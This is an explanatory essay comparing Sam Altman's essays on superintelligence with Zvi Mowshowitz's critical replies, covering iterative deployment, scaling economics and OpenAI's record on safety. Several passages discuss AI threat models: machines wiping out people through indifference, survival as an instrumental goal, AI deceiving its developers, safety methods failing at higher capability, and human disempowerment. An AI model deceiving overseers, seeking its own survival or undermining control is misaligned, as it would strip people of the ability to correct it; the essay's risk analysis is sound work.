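# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Sam Altman's essays, from "The Intelligence Age" to "The Gentle Singularity"

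## Who are the two writers, and what do the four essays say?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published four essays on where artificial intelligence is heading: *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024), *Reflections* (January 2025), *Three Observations* (February 2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, replied to each of them. Altman forecasts machines more intelligent than people, possibly within years, and expects great prosperity to follow. Mowshowitz accepts much of the forecast about the machines, but objects that Altman passes over the danger that they could kill or displace people.

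Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Definitions vary, and in *Three Observations* Altman concedes that the term is "weakly defined"; he uses it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* quotes OpenAI's earlier phrase for it, "vastly smarter than humans". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

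### The two writers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founders announced it in December 2015, according to OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). It became widely known when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later the nonprofit's board fired Altman without warning, and he returned within days. In September 2024, the same week Altman published the first essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company outside the board's control. Mowshowitz had followed the firing and the restructuring plan closely, and his replies show throughout that he distrusts Altman because of them.

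Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked as a trader before he began writing about AI. He publishes a numbered roundup of AI news every week and longer pieces on single subjects in between. In its notes to *Pick Your Poison*, the podcast The Cognitive Revolution puts his output at more than five long posts a week and calls him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle".

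Mowshowitz's reply to the first essay is part of his weekly roundup *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off*, whose title refers to OpenAI's restructuring, not to the essay. *AI #81* appeared on 12 September 2024, so the weekly schedule puts #83 on 26 September, three days after Altman posted. The other replies are *OpenAI #10: Reflections* (January 2025), *The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales* (February 2025) and *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (June 2025).

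In his longer replies, Mowshowitz quotes a passage of Altman's text, sometimes several paragraphs long, and answers it directly underneath before moving to the next. Readers can therefore check his criticism against Altman's own words, at least for the passages he chose to quote. He records agreement as well as disagreement. In *OpenAI #10*, he calls Altman's account of the firing about as good a statement as one could expect from Altman, but in the next sentence denies that the affair strengthened OpenAI's governance. He also compares the essay with Altman's Bloomberg interview from the same week. *AI #83*, by contrast, gives *The Intelligence Age* only a few paragraphs, under the heading "Quiet Speculations", and they read more like a first reaction than a full answer.

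### "A few thousand days"

Altman makes a single optimistic case across his essays. He argues that AI improves predictably as developers spend more on it, and that any given level of AI keeps getting cheaper. He expects cheap intelligence to speed up science and production until most goods are abundant, and he argues that releasing AI gradually gives society time to adjust. He adds to this case from one essay to the next, and his tone grows more confident.

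*The Intelligence Age* opens with the prediction that in the next couple of decades people will be able to do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. Altman credits deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data, which he writes worked and "got predictably better with scale". Lockwood, in notes on the essay, reads this as a sign that the leading models will keep needing bigger, faster and more expensive supercomputers. In what Altman calls a narrow way to look at history, people built up enough knowledge over thousands of years to make computer chips out of melted sand, and with electricity those chips now produce better and better AI. Siegler picked out this passage on his site Spyglass.

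Most press coverage focused on one sentence, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman added that it might take longer, but that he was confident we would get there. He did not say how many thousands he meant. If the count starts on the essay's date, 2,000 days ends on 16 March 2030 and 3,000 days on 10 December 2032. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, called the phrase "pretty open-ended" and stretched it to 5,000 days. That is just short of 14 years and would end in June 2038. By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed since the essay.

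Mowshowitz misreported this sentence. In *AI #83* he welcomed "a claimed timeline for AGI", but Altman had written of superintelligence. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence* also conflated the two, saying that superintelligence is more commonly known as AGI. OODA Loop, a technology news site, distinguished them, describing AGI as matching human intelligence across many tasks and superintelligence as surpassing it. An AI that matches a capable person should arrive before one that outclasses everybody, so a forecast of superintelligence by the early 2030s implies AGI some time earlier. Mowshowitz's reading therefore makes Altman sound more cautious than he was. The mistake does not affect Mowshowitz's main objection, which concerns what such an AI would do, not when it would arrive. By January 2025 he was distinguishing the two stages himself.

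Altman imagines virtual tutors who can teach any child any subject, in any language and at whatever pace the child needs, along with similar improvements in healthcare and software of any kind on request. Eventually, he expects people to fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics. He also warns that labour markets could change significantly, for good and bad, though he thinks most jobs will change more slowly than people expect. He adds that AI needs a great deal of energy and many chips. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports him as saying that if computing power stays scarce, countries could fight wars over AI and it could become a tool for the rich. Altman's solution is to build more infrastructure and make computing cheap.

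### AGI and gradual release

*Reflections* is mostly a memoir. Altman looks back over nearly nine years of OpenAI, including the surprise success of ChatGPT. Its weekly users had grown from about 100 million to more than 300 million since his firing, which he calls "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He also admits that the founders had no idea at the start that they would have to build a product company or need so much capital.

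The forecast takes up a few paragraphs near the end. Altman writes that OpenAI is now confident it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He thinks the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He says OpenAI is beginning to aim past AGI, at superintelligence, because superintelligent tools could speed up discovery far beyond what people manage alone. He grants that this sounds like science fiction, and recalls that people once thought the same of OpenAI's plan to build AGI.

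He also describes OpenAI's approach to safety here, which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases each system in steps, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next release. Altman considers this the best way to make an AI system safe. The argument is strong for faults that show up in ordinary use, since no laboratory can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will try. Each release also gives governments and employers some warning of what is coming. Mowshowitz guesses that the policy has on balance been good for safety so far, but he does not believe that it can solve alignment for superintelligent systems.

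### Three claims about economics

Altman puts the economic side of his case most exactly in *Three Observations*. His starting point is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data. In symbols, with k as a constant:

intelligence ≈ k × log₁₀(resources)

Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds as much intelligence as going from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Each equal step in intelligence therefore takes ten times the resources of the one before. Altman takes this as good news, because the gains have stayed predictable over many orders of magnitude and he sees no level of spending at which they stop.

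Altman next observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, so a task that costs $100 today would cost $10 in a year and 10 cents in three years. As evidence, he says the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies charge) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, which would give only about 32-fold over a year and a half. He compares the tenfold rate with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of about 1.6 a year.

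Together, these claims imply that if the next step up in intelligence costs ten times as much to run, and prices fall tenfold in a year, a customer with a fixed budget can afford one more step every year.

Altman's remaining claim is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Under exponential growth, each equal step in intelligence would multiply the value by the same factor. Under super-exponential growth, the factor itself rises, say from 5 to 10 to 20. Each step costs ten times more than the one before, so the value per dollar rises once the factor passes ten, and Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. This claim is the weakest of the three as evidence, because he gives no figures for it and it is hard to say what a linear increase would be without an agreed unit of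 intelligence.

To show what the numbers could mean for work, Altman asks readers to imagine an AI software engineer as capable as someone a few years into a job at a top company, on tasks up to a couple of days long. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asks them to imagine a million of these, and the same in every other field of knowledge work. He expects many goods to become much cheaper, while the prices of luxury goods and land may rise even more sharply. By 2035, he writes, anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

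Altman does not expect the gains to spread evenly on their own. He writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and he is open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI use. He expects some major safety decisions and limitations that will be unpopular. He still wants to lean towards giving individuals more control over AI as AGI approaches, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using it for mass surveillance.

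### A takeoff under way

By June 2025 Altman was describing the change as something that had already begun. The singularity in the title of *The Gentle Singularity* is the point at which machines begin to drive progress so fast that nobody can forecast what follows. Altman writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can escape. He believes the least likely part of the work is done, because the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 were the hard ones to find. In his rough timetable, agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that can work out new insights would likely follow in 2026, and robots that can do real-world tasks might come in 2027.

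Altman says that feedback loops drive the takeoff. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since the systems do not yet rewrite their own code. He notes that the rate of progress will obviously be quite different if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. The money that AI earns also pays for more data centres. Later, robots could run the whole supply chain that builds more robots, chip factories and data centres.

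Altman says scientists have told him that AI has already made them two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not then doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz sided with Altman, using an answer from OpenAI's o3-pro model that pay depends on bargaining and contracts rather than raw output, and lags technical change by years. Altman's claim still rests on hearsay, but the wage figures do not disprove it.

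Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, so one kilowatt-hour covers roughly 2,900 queries. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI observed that Altman's figure is close to Epoch's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours.

Altman thinks the change will be gentle because people get used to things. They marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a novel. He compares progress to an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of exponential curves. If a quantity doubles every year, its gain in the coming year roughly equals all its growth so far, whichever year you start from. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects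 the world to grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also expects people to find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution, partly because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines. He says a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake, and he hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us.

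Altman does raise alignment in this essay. He writes that because hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, even a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm. He proposes solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

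## What did Mowshowitz say the first three essays leave out about risk?

Mowshowitz complains that in the first three essays Altman never considers what the AI itself might do once it is more capable than its users. Altman names several dangers in *The Intelligence Age* and *Three Observations*: upheaval in the job market, wars over scarce computing power, a shift of power from labour to capital, and surveillance by authoritarian governments. In each case, the harm comes from what people do with AI or from changes in the economy. In *Reflections* he asks for care but names no particular danger.

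### The "mere tool" objection

In *AI #83*, Mowshowitz welcomes the optimism of *The Intelligence Age* and recommends reading it in full, but he thinks Altman takes the nature of intelligence "fundamentally unseriously". In his view, Altman assumes throughout that AI is a "mere tool" and that people will use all the new capability for human purposes, and does not address the possibility that things could go otherwise.

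Altman's wording supports this. He writes that AI will give people "tools to solve hard problems" and that AI models will carry out tasks "on our behalf". He expects AI systems to eventually be good enough to "help us make better next-generation systems", which casts AI as an assistant even in building its own successors.

Mowshowitz explains elsewhere in *AI #83* why he thinks the omission matters. He quotes a two-step argument that Paul Crowley posted in 2023: people will probably soon build something much smarter than themselves, and that seems pretty dangerous. Mowshowitz accepts that someone might doubt the first step, but he calls it "madness" to reject the second with confidence. Altman predicts superintelligence himself, so he cannot avoid the argument by doubting the first step. Mowshowitz also rejects the assumption that humanity will survive unless something specific goes wrong.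 People need quite specific physical conditions to live, and he sees no reason why machines smarter than people would preserve them unless somebody makes sure they do.

Mowshowitz set out the objection most fully six months later, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (March 2025). He granted that a very capable AI could in theory remain a tool, but doubted that people would leave it as one. If an AI has no goal, he argued, someone will give it one, and if it cannot act on its own, someone will turn it into an agent. Once a human supervisor no longer adds anything to the work, the owner will remove the supervisor. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI suggested that it could avoid this by designing agents that complement people instead of replacing them. Mowshowitz replied that any company that did so would lose to competitors that did not, and that only international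 coordination could keep companies to such designs.

Mowshowitz argues that even if researchers solved alignment completely and no AI turned against anyone, competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because at each step the AI would do the job better. The result would be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any sudden takeover. The argument is weaker where laws or customers require a human to decide, and Mowshowitz does not show how quickly competition would erode those requirements. But the pressure would be strong if AI became cheap and better than people at most intellectual work, as Altman expects.

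Mowshowitz overstates when he writes that *The Intelligence Age* contains no admission of the real risks, dangers or challenges. Near the end, Altman says that the new age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges", that it "will not be an entirely positive story", and that people owe it to themselves to work out how to "navigate the risks in front of us". He also calls for work to start now on minimizing AI's harms. A reader could take these phrases to include loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems.

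Altman gives no sign that he meant this. His one example of a harm is disruption to the labour market, and his only other concrete warning is about scarce computing power. *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) similarly summed up the drawbacks he concedes as "some distribution problems". Altman also writes that "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge", because deep learning works and "we will solve the remaining problems". Mowshowitz worried that Altman had come to think it best to pretend the most important challenges mostly do not exist. He could not know what Altman privately believed, but he was right that the essay contains nothing about AI acting against human wishes. He compared this omission with a far blunter warning Altman wrote in 2015.

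### Learning by releasing

In his reply to *Reflections*, Mowshowitz writes that Altman says "only this" on safety, and quotes two sentences. In one, Altman argues for gradual release. In the other, he says OpenAI should be a world leader in safety and alignment research and guide that research with feedback from real use.

The full essay says slightly more about risk. Altman also says that OpenAI is committed to advancing its thinking on safety, and he ends the forecast by stressing "the need to act with great care" and saying that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company". Mowshowitz quotes the last two remarks further down. His complaint still stands, because Altman doesn't name a danger in any of these three remarks, even though he announces in the same few paragraphs that OpenAI is aiming at superintelligence.

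Altman was more forthcoming in the Bloomberg interview that week, when the interviewer asked whether his sense of the dangers had changed. He said he still expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology. In the long term, he said, an incredibly capable system would bring risks that are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model". He considered these risks real, but believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Sherwood News presented this as an answer about misuse, such as bioweapons. The longer extract that Mowshowitz prints shows that Altman was talking about the long-term risks, so he was proposing to address dangers that are hard to foresee by releasing the systems that might cause them.

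Although Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment has probably helped so far, he sees two drawbacks. Each release spurs competitors and so speeds up the race, and gradual change makes people less alert to danger. He later gave ChatGPT as an example of the first drawback. In his view, its release mainly set off spending on AI across the industry, and it also brought OpenAI capital and turned it into a product company. The safety lessons from ChatGPT have to be weighed against the time lost to the faster race.

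Mowshowitz's main objection is that iterative deployment might stop working when it matters most. Developers can learn from a release only if problems show up while the system is weak enough for people to survive the mistake and correct it, and some problems may appear only above a certain level of ability. An AI too weak to deceive its developers, for instance, gives them little evidence of how it would behave if it could. Mowshowitz expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions fail or no longer match the threat. He thinks it quite likely that safety methods will stop working at the same time as failures become far more dangerous, since greater capability would cause both. He therefore supports iterative deployment only if developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop".

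OpenAI made its own case for the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be just one in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that nobody can predict every alignment problem from theory, so researchers have to test their ideas against real systems and users.

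OpenAI illustrates the older view with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson. He argues that although the full model turned out to be harmless, nobody knew that beforehand, and withholding it let OpenAI find out while it could still change course. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected to the company's account, accusing it of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the document inclines OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If Mowshowitz is right about phase changes, such evidence would often come too late.

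Altman told Bloomberg that shipping products was the only appropriate way to address long-term risk. OpenAI's position is more careful and includes several other ways. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company says, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only technologies that the AI had developed. It also says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It lists undermining human control among the ways a misaligned AI could fail, and acknowledges that the worst outcomes include an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Mowshowitz called OpenAI's document very good given its assumptions.

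These precautions answer part of his objection, because a company that tests a model in isolation can find some dangers before its customers do. But they only work if the tests reveal the danger. OpenAI believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, though it concedes that this is "not yet proven". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued in *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI's plan for preventing superintelligence from killing everyone relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

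Altman defended the policy again in *Ten years*, an anniversary essay that OpenAI published in December 2025. He called the policy "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. Wide adoption shows that companies find the policy workable, but not whether it can cope with superintelligence. It also fits Mowshowitz's worry that each company's habit of releasing models influences the others.

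### Loss of control in *Three Observations*

Altman comes closest to stating the "mere tool" assumption outright in the third essay, *Three Observations*, where he writes that AGI is, in some sense, "just another tool in this ever-taller scaffolding of human progress". In another sense, he adds, it is hard not to say that this time is different, by which he means astonishing economic growth. Mowshowitz replies that there is a third sense, in which AI is by default already moving from tool to agent, and then to entities that compete with people and are better than them at everything except literally being human.

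Mowshowitz's harshest complaint was that Altman does not acknowledge that people might lose control of AI, or that it could threaten humanity's existence in some other way. He wrote that Altman does not raise the possibility even to dismiss it, let alone argue that the risk is worth taking. The full text supports this. Altman comes closest with the phrase "loss of autonomy", but he is referring to what authoritarian governments might do to their own populations with AI.

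Mowshowitz also attacked Altman's sentence "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear". He accused Altman of lying about the most important question ever by pretending that the technical problems were solved. That accusation goes too far, since Altman may have meant only that researchers know how to keep making AI more capable. But Altman then says that public policy and collective opinion matter a lot, as though the remaining difficulties were mainly social. He does not mention that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which his own company conceded in print the following month.

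Mowshowitz saw the same problem in Altman's promise that everyone in 2035 will have "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine." He raised three questions that Altman does not discuss: how people would stay in control in such a world, who would dare to make an important decision instead of handing it to the AI, and what would happen when people directed their geniuses to fight one another.

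### Did Altman vow to override the public?

Altman expects "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". In his most contested reading, Mowshowitz took this as a declaration that OpenAI would push ahead to AGI and beyond because otherwise China would win, putting the whole species at risk against the public's overwhelming preferences.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also posts his articles, understood it differently. The commenter thought Altman was alluding to restrictions, such as models that refuse requests, or a company that holds back its latest models and shares little about them. The commenter also suspected a cynical motive: if OpenAI presents such restrictions as safety measures, the public will get angry at the idea of AGI safety instead of at Altman.

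The commenter's account of what would be unpopular fits the text much better. A limitation restricts something, and these limitations are "related to AGI safety". In the sentence before, Altman says that many at OpenAI expect to give people more control over the technology, including by open-sourcing more, and that safety and individual empowerment "will require trade-offs". He then concedes that some safety measures will be unpopular, in a clause beginning with "While", before saying that OpenAI should still trend towards individual empowerment. On Mowshowitz's reading, the concession would make little sense, because a vow to press on regardless would not contrast with giving people more freedom. Altman had made a similar point in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he wrote that the company's decisions would require "more caution than many users would like".

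The word "decisions" slightly supports Mowshowitz's reading, since a decision to release a dangerous model could also be unpopular. But Altman doesn't mention speed in the sentence, and he doesn't name China. Nothing in the essay supports the commenter's theory about Altman's motive.

Mowshowitz has a better case about the rest of the sentence, where Altman says the only other likely path is authoritarian surveillance. Altman weighs the freedom of AI users against tyranny and leaves out the possibility that neither users nor governments will control the AI. Mowshowitz recast Altman's sentence as a warning that any safety precaution would hand victory to the authoritarians. Altman did not go that far, because he expects OpenAI to impose some precautions.

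### The OpenAI Foundation in 2026

Mowshowitz made much the same complaint a year later about the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company. Taylor (2026), who chairs its board, set out its plans on 24 March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the coming year on areas including health research and "AI resilience". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would lead the resilience work, which addresses the "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI". In his own announcement, quoted in Business Today (2026), Altman called it critical that the world's thinking about safety "include a resilience-style approach".

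In the second part of *AI #161*, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman was using the "same old generic" language about challenges and complex effects. He wrote that AI will bring the risk that it will kill everyone, and that Altman could not say so even when describing a foundation whose mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity. He praised choosing Jacob Trefethen to run the health programme and agreed that curing diseases is a good cause, but thought many other foundations could do that work.

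He also objected that $1 billion was too little, since he valued the foundation at more than $100 billion and this was less than 1% of its assets. He said the law usually requires foundations to spend at least 5% a year, which would be more than $5 billion, and argued that anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years should spend even faster. The journalist Kelsey Piper was more positive, and Mowshowitz thought this was because she had expected nothing. The foundation did include the safety of AI models in its resilience programme, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

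## How do the essays compare with what Altman said earlier?

In 2015, nine years before *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote two blog posts describing in detail how AI might destroy humanity. He was then head of Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. A reader later reprinted the posts in full as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. Altman opened by calling the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

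### The warnings of 2015

Altman thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through hostility, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria in the way, not because we bear them ill will. He also noted that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted, as he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. Even if nobody told a program to survive and reproduce, doing so would help it with many other objectives. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for people to survive such a machine.

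In his earlier writing, Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to admit that such a machine would be dangerous and then assume it was impossible or certainly far off.

In the second post he asked governments to regulate AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the rules might require developers to work only on computers cut off from all networks, to have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, since people would always be the weak link. He did not think a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead. He granted that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote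 that "in my opinion it is not the default case".

He was as blunt in public that June. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be some great companies in the meantime. In the same interview he said that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, which suggests the line was more than a joke.

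### Plain and vague statements in 2023

Altman still talked this way after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In an interview covered by Bove (2023) in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, he said that if AI went badly, it would be "lights-out for all of us". A month later, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), he wrote that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm. He wanted independent audits before new systems came out, and thought the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used in training.

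He also said there that OpenAI would release weaker systems first, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which people have to handle a very powerful AI correctly at the first attempt. In *Reflections* he still recommended gradual release but no longer mentioned such scenarios. In 2015 he had instead proposed isolating advanced systems, and had said nothing about learning from their release.

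Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman did not correct him. He talked about jobs, predicted that the new ones would be far better, and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

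Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction or loss of control. It was fair to call GPT-4 a tool, and Blumenthal had steered him towards jobs, but Altman had written the sentence and knew it was about everyone dying.

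At the same hearing, he suggested that the government license and test the most powerful models, and he supported an international body, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Later that month he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, notes that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Altman was evasive about extinction in front of senators and signed a warning about it within the same month, so his record does not move steadily from alarm in 2015 to calm in 2024.

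### Miotti's two sentences

In his reply to *The Intelligence Age*, Mowshowitz drew the contrast by quoting a post by Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti set Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat beside one from the new essay, in which Altman says that AI may change labour markets significantly in the coming years, but that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think.

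Miotti's striking pairing proves little by itself, because a person could believe both sentences at the same time. One is about superhuman machines that Altman then thought were decades away, and the other is about employment over the next few years. Miotti also chose the most frightening line from a post that was meant to frighten readers, and a mild line from an essay that was meant to encourage them.

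The full texts support Miotti better than the two sentences do. In 2015 Altman thought a good outcome was not the default. In 2024 he thought superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and assured readers that "we will solve the remaining problems". He now expected it much sooner, which should have made the danger more pressing, but he didn't mention it.

The essay's cheerful purpose doesn't explain the omission either. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is a fairer comparison than the 2015 posts, because Altman wrote it as OpenAI's chief executive, only 19 months before *The Intelligence Age*, and partly to promote the company's work. He promised abundance and faster science there too, but he also said that the risks might be existential. So what he chose to publish did change, but the essays can't show whether he had also changed his mind.

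### What did OpenAI promise its first recruits?

Mowshowitz found a similar omission in Altman's account of OpenAI's early days. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that "the pitch was just come build AGI," and that the idea was so heretical it filtered out 99% of the world and left only the really talented, original thinkers.

Mowshowitz agreed that this was a powerful pitch, but denied that it was the whole pitch and accused Altman of trying to rewrite history. According to leaked documents and people who had worked at OpenAI, whom he cited, the company promised to build AGI safely, as a nonprofit and for the benefit of the world, and argued that Google DeepMind could not be trusted to build it first. Many of those who later left said they had joined largely for these reasons.

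The public record supports Mowshowitz. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay from the month OpenAI launched, quotes the new organization's aim of advancing AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Altman described his fear of significant harm to the Senate and immediately added, "It's why we started the company." He may have been answering a narrower question for Bloomberg, about what attracted ambitious researchers to OpenAI when few others would talk about AGI, and that answer could well be true. But the word "just" is wrong, and it leaves safety out of the founding story in the same week that Altman barely mentioned safety in *Reflections*.

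Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added detail in their April 2026 investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They reported that OpenAI's founders had vowed not to put speed ahead of safety, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to join. Mowshowitz discussed their findings in *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal* and concluded that "we are the good guys" had been a key selling point, perhaps the main one, in launching OpenAI.

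### The dismissal and the departures

Altman's account of his dismissal in November 2023 is surprisingly generous to the old board. He told Bloomberg that its members had acted out of "misplaced but genuine conviction" about AGI going wrong. He said he respected one of them, Helen Toner, for telling staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. But he was angry about the weekend that followed. By his account, the board kept assuring him he was coming back and then announced Emmett Shear as the new chief executive, which he called "real deception".

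Mowshowitz disputes this. He says Altman had demanded that the whole board resign and had set public deadlines that threatened to wreck the company, and that the board appointed Shear as a stopgap who was very willing to help Altman return. Altman denies doing anything sneaky, but concedes that he tried to remove several board members and that they "were not happy" with how he went about it. Mowshowitz believes this was the main cause of the firing, and thinks Altman probably lied to board members about one another.

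Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of memos that Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other staff had compiled: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz wrote that the memos contained no smoking gun. This reporting helps explain why Mowshowitz gives Altman so little benefit of the doubt, though it doesn't show what Altman thinks about extinction.

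In *Reflections*, Altman attributes the departures from OpenAI to its unusually fast growth, writing that start-ups lose people each time they reach a new scale. Mowshowitz accepts that some turnover was inevitable, but says growth does not explain why the company lost almost all of its senior safety researchers.

A promise that OpenAI broke strengthens his complaint. In 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling superintelligence, and pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It warned that failing to solve alignment might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, the year of Altman's first essay. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied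 that alignment work continues at OpenAI and is among its largest research programmes. Mowshowitz grants that the work is worth doing, but doubts that it will scale to superintelligence.

### Why did Altman's tone change?

Altman may have come to think the danger smaller, or easier to manage. He told The New Yorker that "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". In a September interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said that AI so far "has gone better than people thought it was going to go", and that developers have better tools to meet the challenge as it gets harder. Years of experience with models that mostly did as they were told could reasonably have reassured him, since he had formed his fears in 2015, before such models existed.

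The best evidence against this explanation is Altman's remark to Bloomberg in January 2025 that he still had "roughly the same short-, medium- and long-term risk profiles". If he meant that, he left the danger out of *Reflections* for some other reason. He might have meant only that the list of risks was the same, and thought each less likely. But he also kept voicing fears in conversation. Six weeks after he posted *The Gentle Singularity*, Fortune's *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (2025) covered his appearance on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Platformer quotes a podcast from the same year in which he likened work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?"

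All this fits better with a decision about what to put in writing than with a change of belief. OpenAI's language softened in the same way. In a policy paper of April 2026, the company listed the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among the risks, so it had not stopped believing in the danger. But it had written of human extinction in 2023, and now it wrote that without effective mitigation "people will be harmed". In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz replied that nobody who took those risks seriously would talk like that.

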